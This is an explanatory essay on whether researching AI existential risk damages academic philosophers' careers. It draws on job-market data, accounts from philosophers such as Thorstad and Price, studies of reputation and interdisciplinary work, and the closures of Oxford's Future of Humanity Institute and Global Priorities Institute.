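# Whether working on AI existential risk harms academic philosophers' careers

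## How academic philosophy judges its members, and how this work could count against them

A small number of academic philosophers work on whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or permanently wreck humanity's prospects, and people in the profession disagree about how the topic affects a career. Some think it harms a philosopher's reputation and job prospects. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Huw Price (2022) recalls remarking in 2012, while he and others were planning a Cambridge centre on such risks, that some of its intended topics had a poor reputation and seemed "a bit flakey". *Philosophy academia*, an 80,000 Hours career guide that dates largely from 2019, suggests that philosophers may do better to wait for tenure before turning to socially important research if they expect the move to derail their advancement. Others think the topic is now harmless,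 or even an asset. They can point to *AI in the philosophy job market*, in which Charles Lassiter (2026) found that the share of job advertisements mentioning AI rose from about 1% in 2013 to 16% in 2025. The editor of the news site Daily Nous, introducing Lassiter's analysis, described AI as catching up with established applied fields such as bioethics.

Both camps could be right, because they are often talking about different things.

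### What counts as this work

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, though usage varies. In *Existential risk, creativity & well-adapted science*, Adrian Currie (2018) prefers to count only threats to something's existence, and sees no pressing need for a standard definition.

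Work on AI existential risk is about whether and how advanced AI could cause such a catastrophe, and it includes papers that conclude the danger is small. It overlaps with longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and with global priorities research, which is academic work, mainly in philosophy and economics, on how to do the most good with limited resources. All of this is only one part of the philosophy of AI. Lassiter's search terms included machine learning, neural networks and robotics, and the advertised jobs are in ethics, mind, logic and the philosophy of computation. His total therefore includes jobs such as teaching algorithmic fairness, which don't show how a department would treat an applicant whose papers are about extinction. Some advertisements are closer to existential risk. PhilJobs, the main job board for English-speaking philosophy,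 has listed a tenure-track post with the specialization "AI Ethics or Safety".

People also conflate arguing that AI may be catastrophic, publishing on the question at all, and having ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors fund some of this research. If a committee thinks the topic silly, it will hold the work against philosophers who think the fears overblown as well as those who share them. If it dislikes the movement or its money, it may not object to those critics, but it may object to a philosopher who writes about population ethics on a fellowship from an effective altruist donor and never mentions AI.

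### The path to a permanent post

According to figures from 80,000 Hours, people who succeed usually spend five to seven years in a PhD, two or three in postdoctoral fellowships or other short-term jobs, and five to nine on the tenure track, a probationary post that leads to a decision on a permanent one. In total, they take twelve to nineteen years to get a permanent post. The jobs are usually at different universities, often in different countries, so a new group of strangers reviews the candidate's record at each step.

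Hiring committees look at peer-reviewed papers, letters of recommendation, a writing sample and teaching. Papers matter so much because every applicant has complimentary letters and a polished sample, so a publication is one of the few ways to stand out, according to advice to graduate students at the University of Illinois (2024). The same advice urges students to have something under review by the end of their third year, so they have to choose a topic long before they know how hiring committees will view it.

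Philosophers' careers depend partly on how many papers they publish and where. Travis LaCroix's *Publishing, Teaching, and the Philosophy Job Market* (2026) uses a 2025 survey by Academic Philosophy Data and Analysis (APDA), which tracks what becomes of philosophy PhDs. In the figures published on Daily Nous, the median philosopher had one article at graduation and four by their first permanent job. The means were higher, at 2.01 and 5.45, because a few people publish a great deal. The most prestigious journals are a handful of general ones, including *Philosophical Review*, *Mind* and *Noûs*.

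A philosopher with a strong record can still work in the wrong area for the jobs available. Carolyn Dicey Jennings notes in *Area of Specialization, Gender, and Placement* that many departments advertise only within a particular area of specialization, the research field a candidate claims, and that the number of jobs in each area changes from year to year. A typical advertisement in Western University's *Job Postings* is for a tenure-track post in metaphysics, epistemology or logic, starting in July 2026. It lists publications in leading journals and invited talks among the evidence of promise. A philosopher who works on AI catastrophe could apply as an epistemologist, but the application would depend on whether the committee read the papers as epistemology.

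Permanent posts are scarce whatever the topic. *Placement, Program Ratings, Student Comments, and Keywords* (Jennings 2026) covers 6,314 people who finished philosophy PhDs between 2014 and 2024. Of these, 40% had permanent academic jobs, 34% had temporary academic jobs, and 17% worked outside academia. APDA had no employment record for the rest. Among the most recent graduates, 34% had permanent academic jobs, up from 30% for the equivalent group in a 2022 report, though APDA's records for recent years are less complete. US philosophy departments hired about 410 permanent faculty for 2023–24, had been losing about 620 faculty a year, and admitted 570 new doctoral students, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Philosophy Departments* profile.

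### What a claim of harm has to show

"Harm" can mean losing standing, losing a job to someone else, or failing to get tenure, and one can happen without the others. Price, for example, published an essay in 2015 arguing that cold fusion deserved serious attention. Some commentators wondered what it would do to his reputation, and a physicist on the selection committee for an anthology of science writing vetoed a later version. Price held a named chair at Cambridge throughout, but the same reaction might have ended a second-year postdoc's career.

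Harm at the tenure stage would be hard to see in records of tenure denials, because philosophers who expect to be denied can leave before the decision. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences survey, American departments granted tenure to about 130 philosophers a year and denied it to none, while 50 a year left before a decision. Presumably some of the 50 went to better jobs and others had been warned that the vote would go badly.

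Any such harm means that a philosopher's prospects were worse than they would have been with another topic. Nobody can observe how that other career would have gone, and an unsuccessful job search is weak evidence of harm when most PhDs of the past decade are not in permanent academic posts. There is also no one obvious comparison group. Jennings's analysis of 2021–2026 graduates, reported in Daily Nous' *Placement & AOS*, found higher permanent placement in value theory and history than in the areas around language, epistemology, metaphysics, mind, science and logic. AI existential risk draws on both ethics and decision theory, so whether someone working on it seems to have done well could depend on which group they are compared with.

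Philosophers who choose the topic may also differ from those who do not, which can make comparisons between their careers misleading (a selection effect). Suppose, to invent an example, that graduates of prestigious programmes have a 60% chance of a permanent post and everyone else has 30%, and that writing on AI catastrophe cuts anyone's chance by a sixth, to 50% and 25%. Of 100 people who take up the topic, 80 come from prestigious programmes; of 100 who work on something else, 20 do. The AI group would then get 40 + 5 = 45 posts and the other group 12 + 24 = 36. The AI group does better overall, even though the topic lowers the chances of everyone in it.

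If there is no penalty, but 40 of the 80 prestigious graduates in the AI group go to technology companies without applying to a university, the AI group gets 24 + 6 = 30 posts against the same 36. The difference looks like a penalty even though there is none.

Both halves of the example have some factual support. Kino Zhao, in *Prestige, Career Paths, and Job Satisfaction Among Recent Philosophy PhDs*, reports that graduates of more prestigious programmes are more likely both to want academic jobs and to get them. The archive of Daily Nous' *Philosophy Job Market* posts from 2026 includes a running list of philosophers who work in or with AI firms. The advice to wait for tenure also distorts the evidence, because if young philosophers follow it, the people visibly working on AI catastrophe will disproportionately be those whose careers a hiring committee can no longer harm. Philosophers who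 avoided the work altogether for fear of such harm will not appear in the data.

### How the damage could happen

Price coined the term "reputation trap" for subjects so discredited that anyone who takes them seriously risks being discredited too. His main example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions can release useful heat at around room temperature. Many laboratories failed to reproduce the effect after its announcement in 1989, and from then on, in Price's account, the bad reputation sustained itself. Respectable scientists stayed away for fear of damaging their own reputations. Those who stayed in the field already looked disreputable, so nobody weighed their evidence. *Nature* took a stance against the subject, positive results had to go to the few journals willing to take the risk, and their absence from the best journals seemed to confirm the field's bad reputation.

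A committee member in a philosophy department who has read none of the literature on AI takeover might associate a dissertation on the subject with science fiction and judge the candidate unserious. A supervisor who foresees this might steer the next student towards a safer topic, which would keep the literature small and unfamiliar.

Price has much less evidence that AI risk was ever in such a trap than he has for cold fusion. He has the remark from 2012 and a 2017 Cambridge workshop where speakers whom the organisers called mavericks discussed controversial fields, including AI risk. By 2023, in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price was stressing that leading computer scientists shared the worry and that these were "not fringe figures". If there had been a trap in computer science, it was much weaker by then. Philosophers' attitudes may or may not have changed in the same way.

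Philosophers who do this work could also lose out even if nobody looks down on it. Currie, who wrote his paper while at the Cambridge centre, argues that the incentives of modern science suit the study of existential risk badly. He distinguishes "cold" searches, which work methodically through ideas close to what a community already believes, from "hot" searches, which jump to distant ones. Scientists depend on their peers for approval and money, funders want explicit goals in advance, and jobs are so scarce that people make the safest choices they can, all of which favours cold searches. Currie thinks existential risks from new technology call for hot searches, because these risks have no precedent, involve tangled systems that nobody can isolate and study piece by piece, and may come from sources that nobody has thought of yet.

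Currie's most relevant point for philosophers is that the extra effort of working with other fields can hurt a career, particularly early on. The best-regarded journals in a field mostly publish its core work, so interdisciplinary papers end up in less respected journals. University departments, which are mostly built around single disciplines, also reward core work.

Currie's account may apply only partly to philosophers. He is writing about science, he calls his list of causes speculative, and several items on it involve large laboratories and competitive grants. Philosophers mostly write alone and apply for grants less often than most academics. They can also recast a question about AI catastrophe as a problem in decision theory or ethics and send it to a philosophy journal, though this is harder when their argument depends on facts about machine learning. Currie himself went on to a lectureship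 at Exeter, according to an interview with CRASSH, a Cambridge humanities centre, but one appointment cannot show how the work affects careers on average.

A shortage of qualified referees might also harm careers, though this is an inference from Currie's account of gatekeeping and no one has measured it. An editor who receives a paper on whether an AI would resist shutdown needs a referee who knows both the philosophy and the technical work. If few exist, the paper waits, or goes to a specialist in another area who objects to premises that the field takes for granted. Even ordinary papers commonly take between six months and a few years from submission to publication, so one further delay can push publication past the end of a fixed-term contract. A small field could also help the philosophers in it, because the available referees may know and like one another's work.

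People who worry about catastrophe often want to reach governments and the public, so they write reports and give interviews. 80,000 Hours warns that public engagement can set back a philosopher's career by taking time from research and by making the philosopher seem less rigorous. One article can take a year to write, so a year spent on a policy report could mean one fewer article, when the median new permanent hire has four. However, teaching and publication records were statistically independent in LaCroix's data, which suggests that other work need not reduce publications. Britain's national research assessment also rewards some public engagement, basing 25% of the result on social impact. Any penalty for public engagement would apply equally to work on other topics, such as pensions.

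### Whether the profession would be wrong to filter

Price thinks that dismissing unlikely catastrophes is a serious mistake. His slogan is "big bang, low bar": the worse a possible outcome, the less probable it needs to be before people should take it seriously. Suppose that investigating a danger takes resources worth *c*, that ignoring a real one does harm worth *L*, and that investigation would avert that harm. Investigating is then worthwhile whenever the probability of the danger exceeds *c*/*L*, a threshold that shrinks towards zero as *L* grows. Price uses commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per ten million flights as a crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from AI that could threaten the species. The burden of proof then falls on those who want to set the worry aside. He accuses *Nature*'s editors of missing this in 2023, when they urged people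 to stop talking about AI doomsday and attend to present harms.

The reply is that most fringe claims are wrong and a profession has to filter them somehow. Price accepts that far more fringe proposals have failed than succeeded, and that reputation traps usefully keep ordinary science stable. His critics on cold fusion mostly accepted the low-bar principle but denied that the subject cleared even a low bar. Later developments have favoured the critics. By 2019 Price had conceded that Andrea Rossi, the inventor whose claims first drew him in, had not produced convincing evidence, and a Google-funded programme at several universities reported that year that it had found no sign of the effect. Price can answer that he was defending attention to cold fusion, not belief in it, and the Google-funded team did recommend further work. Still, the filtering may well have been justified in his best-documented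 example of its harm.

An essay from the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, raises a more general worry by comparing existential risk with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a doubter should believe in God because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. If high stakes can always make up for low probability, we would have to take any sufficiently terrible story seriously. Price's argument therefore needs some independent reason to think the probability is not negligible, and for AI he points to the number of leading researchers who are worried.

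Even if Price is right about AI, it does not follow that a particular department should hire a particular candidate. He is weighing errors by their consequences for humanity, and by that measure overlooking a real catastrophe is by far the worst. A hiring committee bears almost none of those consequences, but it has to live with a bad appointment, which may last thirty years, so its own incentives favour the safer candidate.

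## What philosophers report, and what studies of reputation show

David Thorstad, an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University, has given one of the most detailed accounts of hostility in philosophy to work on AI existential risk, though he thinks the risk is small. He spent three years as a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which had ties to effective altruism, and has since published papers arguing that longtermists overrate the value of preventing extinction. In *David Thorstad*, an interview by Pierson and Gibert for the podcast Bio(un)ethical, he said that editors at two journals in a row had rejected his paper on whether AI systems would seek power. He read out comments from one editor, who thought the arguments he was criticising ranged from "silly napkin math" to speculative metaphysics and computer science, and that little of it was philosophy. The editor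 also worried that publishing even a critical paper would make those arguments look legitimate.

The rejected paper was apparently a version of what became Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which followed a 2024 working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. People who fear an AI takeover often start from the claim that power would help an AI achieve almost any goal. Thorstad replies that this does not show an AI would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Any ethicist would recognise that argument as philosophy. In later sections, however, he criticises a theorem about reward functions that Alexander Turner and colleagues presented at a machine-learning conference, and an editor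 could reasonably wonder whether that material belongs in a philosophy journal. The paper may therefore have been rejected partly because of the topic's reputation and partly because it seemed to belong to another discipline.

Thorstad says he hears similar things from people whom he respects and who will influence his career. They compare his work to refuting QAnon. They are grateful that somebody does it, but they think it is "not the kind of thing an academic does to win tenure". He also expects some tenure reviewers to think his earlier paper on whether AI could rapidly improve its own intelligence is too speculative. Thorstad argues against predictions of doom, so a dislike of people who make them would not explain these reactions. His account suggests that the topic itself can count against a philosopher, whatever the philosopher concludes.

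Thorstad has a stake in this story, because he agrees with the editor that the arguments for AI catastrophe are mostly not credible, and his side gains support if the profession dismisses them. Leading philosophy journals also reject most submissions, so two rejections are unremarkable, and the editor's stated reasons are much better evidence.

The work has also helped his career. When he was looking for a job in 2020, universities were withdrawing offers because of the pandemic, and the Oxford post, which funded three years of research, required him to spend half his time on longtermism. He credits his later tenure-track job at Vanderbilt to work on AI that was not about existential risk. One of his interviewers, Sophie Gibert, was about to move from a fellowship at New York University to an assistant professorship at the University of Pennsylvania, and she and her co-host said that effective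 altruist funders had supported their research. Taking the movement's money evidently did not rule out a good job, but her podcast is about bioethics, and we can infer little from her case about how a committee would treat a specialist in AI catastrophe.

### Neglect without hostility

Philosophers can also neglect a topic without punishing anyone for working on it. In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers observed that academic philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had mostly ignored the idea that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion of intelligence, which could end the human race. The statistician I. J. Good, an eminent academic, had set out the basic argument in 1965 to little response, and most later discussion took place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by an independent institute. Chalmers suggested that the idea's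 "highly speculative flavor" might explain the academic resistance, which he called a shame, but he did not mention anyone losing a job over it.

Chalmers was one of the best-known philosophers of mind when he wrote this. He had been interested in these ideas since he was a student, and an invitation to speak at a 2009 conference on the singularity spurred him to think further about them. His 2012 reply to commentators answers a symposium of 26 contributions, and the Australian National University's entry for the original paper lists 427 citations. A graduate student could not have counted on that reception for the same paper, so his experience fits the advice to wait for tenure, although he does not say that he waited for that reason.

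Ordinary incentives may explain much of the neglect. Alexandru Volacu, an associate professor at the University of Bucharest, wants political philosophers to take AI extinction risk seriously. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Political Philosophers*, he says that the pressure to publish makes people specialise narrowly and stay with what they know, and he compares his colleagues to a drunk who looks for his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. The same pressure would keep a philosopher away from any unfamiliar subject, even a respected one.

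Some philosophers close to AI safety give a similar explanation. According to an informal guess from 2025, only about 50 philosophers engage with effective altruism or AI safety at all, and they get few credible signals that AI developers want or would use philosophical work. The questions are also very hard, and many philosophers have never considered working on them. Social status may matter too. A graduate student whose friends won't discuss the topic enjoys working on it less, and may drop it long before any committee evaluates the work.

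Such testimony is good evidence about people's motives and what they think they risk. If a supervisor warns a student off working on AI catastrophe and the student listens, the warning has changed a career even if the supervisor was wrong about the job market. But testimony is poor evidence of how often this happens, and it rarely shows why a particular person was turned down, because hiring committees seldom explain their decisions to rejected candidates. The speakers are also unrepresentative. Thorstad, Chalmers and Volacu all had permanent or tenure-track jobs when they made these remarks, and philosophers still applying for jobs have good reason not to complain in public about the people doing the hiring.

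### Suspicion of the AI safety community, and the opposite complaint

Much of the recorded academic suspicion comes from computer science, and much of it concerns the people as well as the subject. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, until recently most academics dismissed the community worried about existential risk as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the feeling to suspicion of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Academics disliked that the community published on its own forums, and they found some of the claims there badly overconfident. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds much AI safety work, so the publication had no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem.

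Computer scientists seem to have changed their minds faster than philosophers. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic", and applications to one training programme for safety researchers have risen about twentyfold in three years. But Price notes that some academics have publicly dismissed existential risk from AI. Still, a young computer scientist can now point to many students and well-funded employers who want this work.

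Thorstad's objection to forums suggests that some philosophers share the dislike of how the community publishes. He refuses to answer forum posts in academic papers and says journals tell him they don't want such replies. He will answer the same arguments once they appear in a journal or at a serious conference, which is how he came to write about Turner's theorem. A philosopher who works on AI catastrophe but argues with Chalmers and cites journal articles might therefore avoid some of the suspicion.

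Critics of the field have also reported harm from within it. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer described writing a paper with Luke Kemp that criticised the methods and values of existential risk research. The paper went through 28 versions and about 20 reviewers, and she says that they lost "friends, collaborators, and mentors" over whether to publish it. By her account, some senior scholars tried to stop publication, mostly because they feared it would offend the field's main funders and cost people their grants. She said she did not know whether the fear was justified.

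Several of those funders replied in the comments. One grantmaker said that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutions in his decisions. Another wrote that whoever had predicted a bad reaction did not speak for Open Philanthropy, and the head of a third fund said it was interested in paying for critiques. These replies are somewhat reassuring, but a funder who did hold a grudge would be unlikely to say so publicly. One commenter thought the bad reaction was mostly because the paper attempted too much and argued for too little of it. An outsider cannot easily tell whether reviewers disliked the paper's target or its quality, and the same is true of Thorstad's editor.

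Thorstad says his managers at Oxford also gave him a lot of flak for refusing to respond to forum posts. A researcher at an institute that donors built around this subject may therefore have to please both the institute, which may want answers to arguments its supporters care about, and a future philosophy department, which may regard those answers as a waste of time.

### Fear of crying wolf

In *Crying wolf*, psychologists Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants to test a related worry, that people hesitate to warn about unlikely disasters because they fear blame if nothing happens. Caviola worked at the Global Priorities Institute, so he too belonged to a field that gives such warnings.

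In one study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that a dangerous new virus would emerge within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, money that would be wasted if the virus never appeared. The researchers told half of them that a warning would carry their name and the other half that it would be anonymous. On a seven-point scale, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group, while concern about blame averaged 4.12 and 2.90 respectively. Being named made people much more worried about blame but only somewhat less willing to warn, and even the named group leaned towards warning.

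A second design compared an unlikely danger with a likely one. Some participants imagined a storm that had a 1% chance of striking but would kill 100 million people. Others imagined one that was 99% likely and would kill a million, so the expected number of deaths was about a million in both cases. Participants rated their willingness to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously. Willingness averaged 3.67 for the unlikely storm and 3.24 for the likely one, and fear of blame averaged 4.39 for the unlikely storm and 3.65 for the likely one. Someone who correctly estimates a 1% risk and warns about it will still look wrong 99 times out of 100.

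In the closest study to this topic, 500 authors from leading machine-learning conferences imagined warning society about AI over the next five years. They were more worried about criticism for warning of an unlikely but severe AI risk than for warning of a likely but moderate one (3.56 versus 2.96). In another study, 498 elected local officials in the United States imagined warning of a loss of public revenue, and the difference was smaller but in the same direction.

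Most of these results measure the fear of blame, and people could fear blame even if it is rare. In one study that looked at blame directly, judges and lawyers rated a decision to warn of a disaster as less justified when the disaster did not occur, even though the warner had the same information in both cases. Psychologists call this outcome bias. The fear therefore has some basis, at least when the people judging already know the outcome.

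A hiring committee almost always votes years before anyone can know whether advanced AI was safe, so outcome bias can have little effect on its decision. The committee is also reading a paper about decision theory or machine motivation, not a proposal to spend $10 billion. Fear of false alarms can't explain what Thorstad describes either, because he has raised no alarm. His colleagues seem to object that the subject is unserious, which is closer to Price's reputation trap than to a reaction against false alarms.

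The experiments may be more informative about who chooses the topic in the first place. The team also found that people were more reluctant to warn when the evidence was speculative, as it is for AI takeover, and less reluctant when somebody else had already spoken up, as several famous computer scientists now have. A student choosing a dissertation topic in 2026 should therefore have less to fear than one choosing in 2010, if philosophers pay attention to what computer scientists say.

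### What happens to people who cross disciplines

Philosophers who study AI catastrophe often have to learn some machine learning, and there is much better evidence on the careers of interdisciplinary researchers than on the careers of those who work on AI risk. The largest study, *Slow Convergence* (Berkes, Marion and colleagues, 2024), followed 154,021 people who received biomedical PhDs between 1970 and 2013, and measured how interdisciplinary each person's early papers were by the mix of fields in their references. Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% had stopped publishing within about eight years, while it took more than twenty years for half of the moderately interdisciplinary researchers to stop.

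That gap is very large, but it is between the extreme and the middle, and people stop publishing for many reasons. A biologist with unusual computing skills might leave for a better-paid job in industry, just as a philosopher might leave for an AI company. The researchers themselves blame universities. In an article for The Conversation, *Research institutions tout the value of scholarship that crosses disciplines*, Weinberg, Berkes and colleagues write that academia pushes interdisciplinary researchers out, partly because hiring committees drawn from one discipline struggle to judge work that spans several.

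*Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (Zheng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is more directly about hiring. Among more than 30,000 tenure-track academics in a range of fields, those whose doctoral research crossed disciplines were at a disadvantage in getting posts at top universities when they stayed in their own field. However, everyone in the sample already had a tenure-track job, so the study leaves out those who found none, which is the more common outcome in philosophy.

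*Our study shows multidisciplinarity is a risky career move* (Times Higher Education, 2022) reports that the better interdisciplinary scientists perform, the more heavily their colleagues penalise them, because colleagues see high performers as a threat to the status quo. If philosophers behave the same way, writing a brilliant paper on AI takeover would not protect its author from this penalty. But scientists may penalise interdisciplinary work for reasons that matter less in philosophy, where people have long written about physics, law and mathematics without losing their jobs.

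A paper's chances of publication seem to depend more on whether its topic, references and intended audience match than on its label. Researchers at the University of Michigan compared accepted papers with rejected ones, whereas most such studies cover only published papers. They found that the usual penalty disappears when all three match. This suggests that recasting a question about AI catastrophe as decision theory should help most when the paper's references also suit the journal's readers.

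The evidence on funding is thinner. Times Higher Education's *'Bias' against interdisciplinary science 'harms funding chances'* (2025) reports experts' warnings, prompted by a Spanish report, that interdisciplinary work could lose out unless funders assess it differently. These warnings are not measurements of an effect on funding. AI risk is also unusual because private donors have been willing to fund it when ordinary research councils might not.

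Lack of recognition for interdisciplinary work was among the least common complaints of the early-career researchers surveyed in *Navigating interdisciplinary coastal research in the UK*. Half had struggled with a demanding workload, half with the shortage of jobs, and 45% with short-term contracts. Philosophers on successive temporary contracts would probably report much the same problems, whatever their research topic.

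Only some of this research clearly covers the humanities. Mäkinen, Evans and McFarland (2025) interviewed 59 people at one prestigious private university, including department chairs and untenured staff in the humanities, about how departments treat interdisciplinary work in tenure decisions. They start from earlier findings that untenured academics struggle to get recognition for such work, but 59 interviews at one rich university are too narrow a sample to show how often it leads to someone being denied tenure. The sociologist Erin Leahey, whose research appears in the National Academies' *Outcomes and Impacts of Convergence*, interviewed scholars who had taken up a second field on a Mellon Foundation fellowship. All of them had tenure before they applied, so they had the job security to experiment.

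Some philosophers of AI catastrophe would also not count as interdisciplinary by the measures in the large studies. Berkes and colleagues look at references, so a paper on the ethics of extinction that cites almost only philosophers would count as conventional, while Thorstad's paper on power-seeking, which covers theorems and agents that hoard keys, would not.

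## What happened to three university institutes

Thorstad and Caviola worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (GPI), and Currie wrote about the incentives of science while at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Institutes like these, which relied heavily on private donors, let philosophers study human extinction without first persuading an ordinary department to hire them. Oxford's two institutes have closed, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in April 2024 and GPI in July 2025. CSER is still open and has recently gained an endowed professorship.

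### The Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with a small part of the more than £70 million that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave to Oxford. FHI's share was enough to employ a few people for three years. According to the journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom wanted to shield his researchers from the routine demands of academic life. They had temporary contracts and no duty to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in the usual academic ways.

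That suited people who wanted to think about superintelligent machines, but it prepared them poorly for the philosophy job market. In 2019 FHI's staff brainstormed about what might destroy the institute and voted on one another's suggestions. The suggestion that too much of their research ended up in private Google documents got 10 votes, and the most popular suggestion got 15 (Ough 2025, *The Anti-Catastrophe League*). A philosopher who had spent five years writing such documents would have struggled to get hired, even by a committee that admired the subject.

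For a long time FHI thrived anyway. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) became a bestseller, Elon Musk donated, and other philanthropists paid for more staff and a programme for young research scholars. Then, in late 2020, Oxford barred FHI from hiring and raising funds. By June 2022 FHI had no more staff than in 2017. In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, decided not to renew the remaining contracts, according to the closing statement quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher there, heard the news in March 2024 from an IT worker who told him he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April.

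The freeze came before the two scandals that people often connect with the closure. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and a leading donor to effective altruist causes, lost his fortune in late 2022 when his exchange, FTX, collapsed and his fraud came to light. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologized for a 1996 email in which he had called black people less intelligent than white people. Oxford suspended him while it investigated. That August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. Bostrom says the university also told him that the email played no part in its decision to close FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

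Someone whom Oxford had consulted about FHI's future wrote in *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, that relations were "already highly dysfunctional" before the email came out. The scandals may still have mattered at the end, because by then FHI badly needed supporters in the university.

Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, thinks the underlying problem was a disagreement about what counts as good work. He told Ough that the faculty cared about well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI cared about "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom had a similar complaint about hiring. He wanted to hire quickly as his research agenda changed, but he thought the faculty would appoint someone to teach ancient philosophy and replace them forty years later with someone else who taught ancient philosophy. If Bowerman is right,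 the faculty might not have objected to a philosopher who published on AI catastrophe in good journals.

Other former staff put much of the blame on FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who went on to run an AI programme at CSER, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Its staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty paid the monthly charges. These lapses sound minor, and Oxford's own procedures were maddening. One FHI administrator counted 308 emails before the institute could spend a small grant that the funder and the university had already approved.

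Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the research scholars programme, resigned in August 2021. In his letter to Bostrom he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty, which Bostrom thinks set FHI back by about a year. The letter can't have caused the freeze, which was already in place, but it is useful evidence because Cotton-Barratt wanted FHI to succeed. FHI also asked its biggest donor, Open Philanthropy, to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff say this was poorly received.

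FHI had also grown larger than its host, the Faculty of Philosophy. It attracted more money and attention than the faculty did, and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. A faculty that has to administer contracts, grants and travel for mathematicians, engineers and biosecurity researchers could reasonably want to stop, even if it thinks existential risk is a worthwhile subject. This fits what Oxford told Bostrom, that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI.

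Oxford gave almost no public explanation for closing FHI. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close the institute as a result. The spokesperson said FHI had made an important contribution to an emerging field, which researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment to Ough, so most of the detailed testimony comes from FHI's side. In the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024) warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete.

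### Did the subject do the damage?

Some evidence suggests that it contributed. An academic from another Oxford department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for FHI. Bostrom complained of a "pressure to conform", according to Cherwell's *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*. But the philosophers may have had low regard for FHI for reasons other than prejudice against its topic. Cremer, a former FHI research scholar whose criticism of the field met such resistance, told Ough that much of the institute's research was low quality.

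But the faculty had housed FHI for fifteen years before the freeze. GPI belonged to the same faculty and shared some of FHI's donors and research questions, yet a former FHI employee recalls that GPI kept hiring when FHI could not. The two institutes also differed in size, leadership and style, so the subject may still have mattered, but it seems unlikely that it was enough on its own to cause a freeze.

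Oxford remained interested in AI after closing FHI. Within four months, it announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, which promised "big-picture thinking" about how AI could help people flourish. Ough notes drily that the lab sounded much like FHI with entirely new staff and more deference to classical philosophy.

Oxford has also kept the Uehiro Oxford Institute, a donor-funded ethics institute in Littlegate House, which was FHI's home for most of its life. According to its *Annual report 2025-26* (2026), gifts from a Japanese foundation make all the institute's work possible, and five new postdoctoral researchers joined during the year. Its research includes AI ethics. FHI had made itself much easier to do without than the Uehiro Institute, which runs a master's degree and helps to teach the faculty's undergraduates. Oxford would have to replace a good deal of teaching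 if the institute closed.

Most of FHI's senior researchers have continued similar work elsewhere. Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a popular book on existential risk, moved to the Oxford Martin School and by 2025 was working at Forethought, a non-profit with no university affiliation. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center, an independent institute in Stockholm. Stuart Armstrong co-founded an AI safety company, and Eric Drexler still works on AI governance. Bostrom told Ough that he had "had my fill of academia".

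Ough does not report any of the five taking an ordinary job in a philosophy department, but this is weak evidence that departments rejected them. Sandberg's doctorate is in computational neuroscience and Drexler is an engineer, so they were unlikely candidates, and Bostrom evidently did not want such a job.

### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) mostly followed academic conventions, whereas Bostrom had tried to free his researchers from them. It opened in 2018 to do global priorities research and to persuade other academics to take it up. According to the institute's *History of GPI*, its researchers published widely in peer-reviewed journals, and it held 20 academic workshops and named its lecture series after the eminent Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit and the eminent Oxford economist Tony Atkinson. It also trained young economists before their doctorates,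 and they went on to universities such as Stanford and MIT. Ough describes it as "less zany than FHI and more academically legible".

In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Eva Vivalt observed that academia is notoriously competitive and promised more mentoring for early-career researchers, including help finding mentors elsewhere. GPI's departing director later explained that the institute had come to see its main task as supporting a network of academics at other universities, since even its postdocs would eventually become faculty somewhere else. A philosopher in a network like that can keep their job even if the central institute closes.

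GPI still needed donors. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling £2,395,000 for GPI's running costs, on top of support it had given in February 2023. The departing director said that Open Philanthropy was never the only funder, but conceded that money had become tighter. GPI now ran its fellowship for PhD students less often, which the director said was because the programme had taken up too much of the researchers' time, not because of funding.

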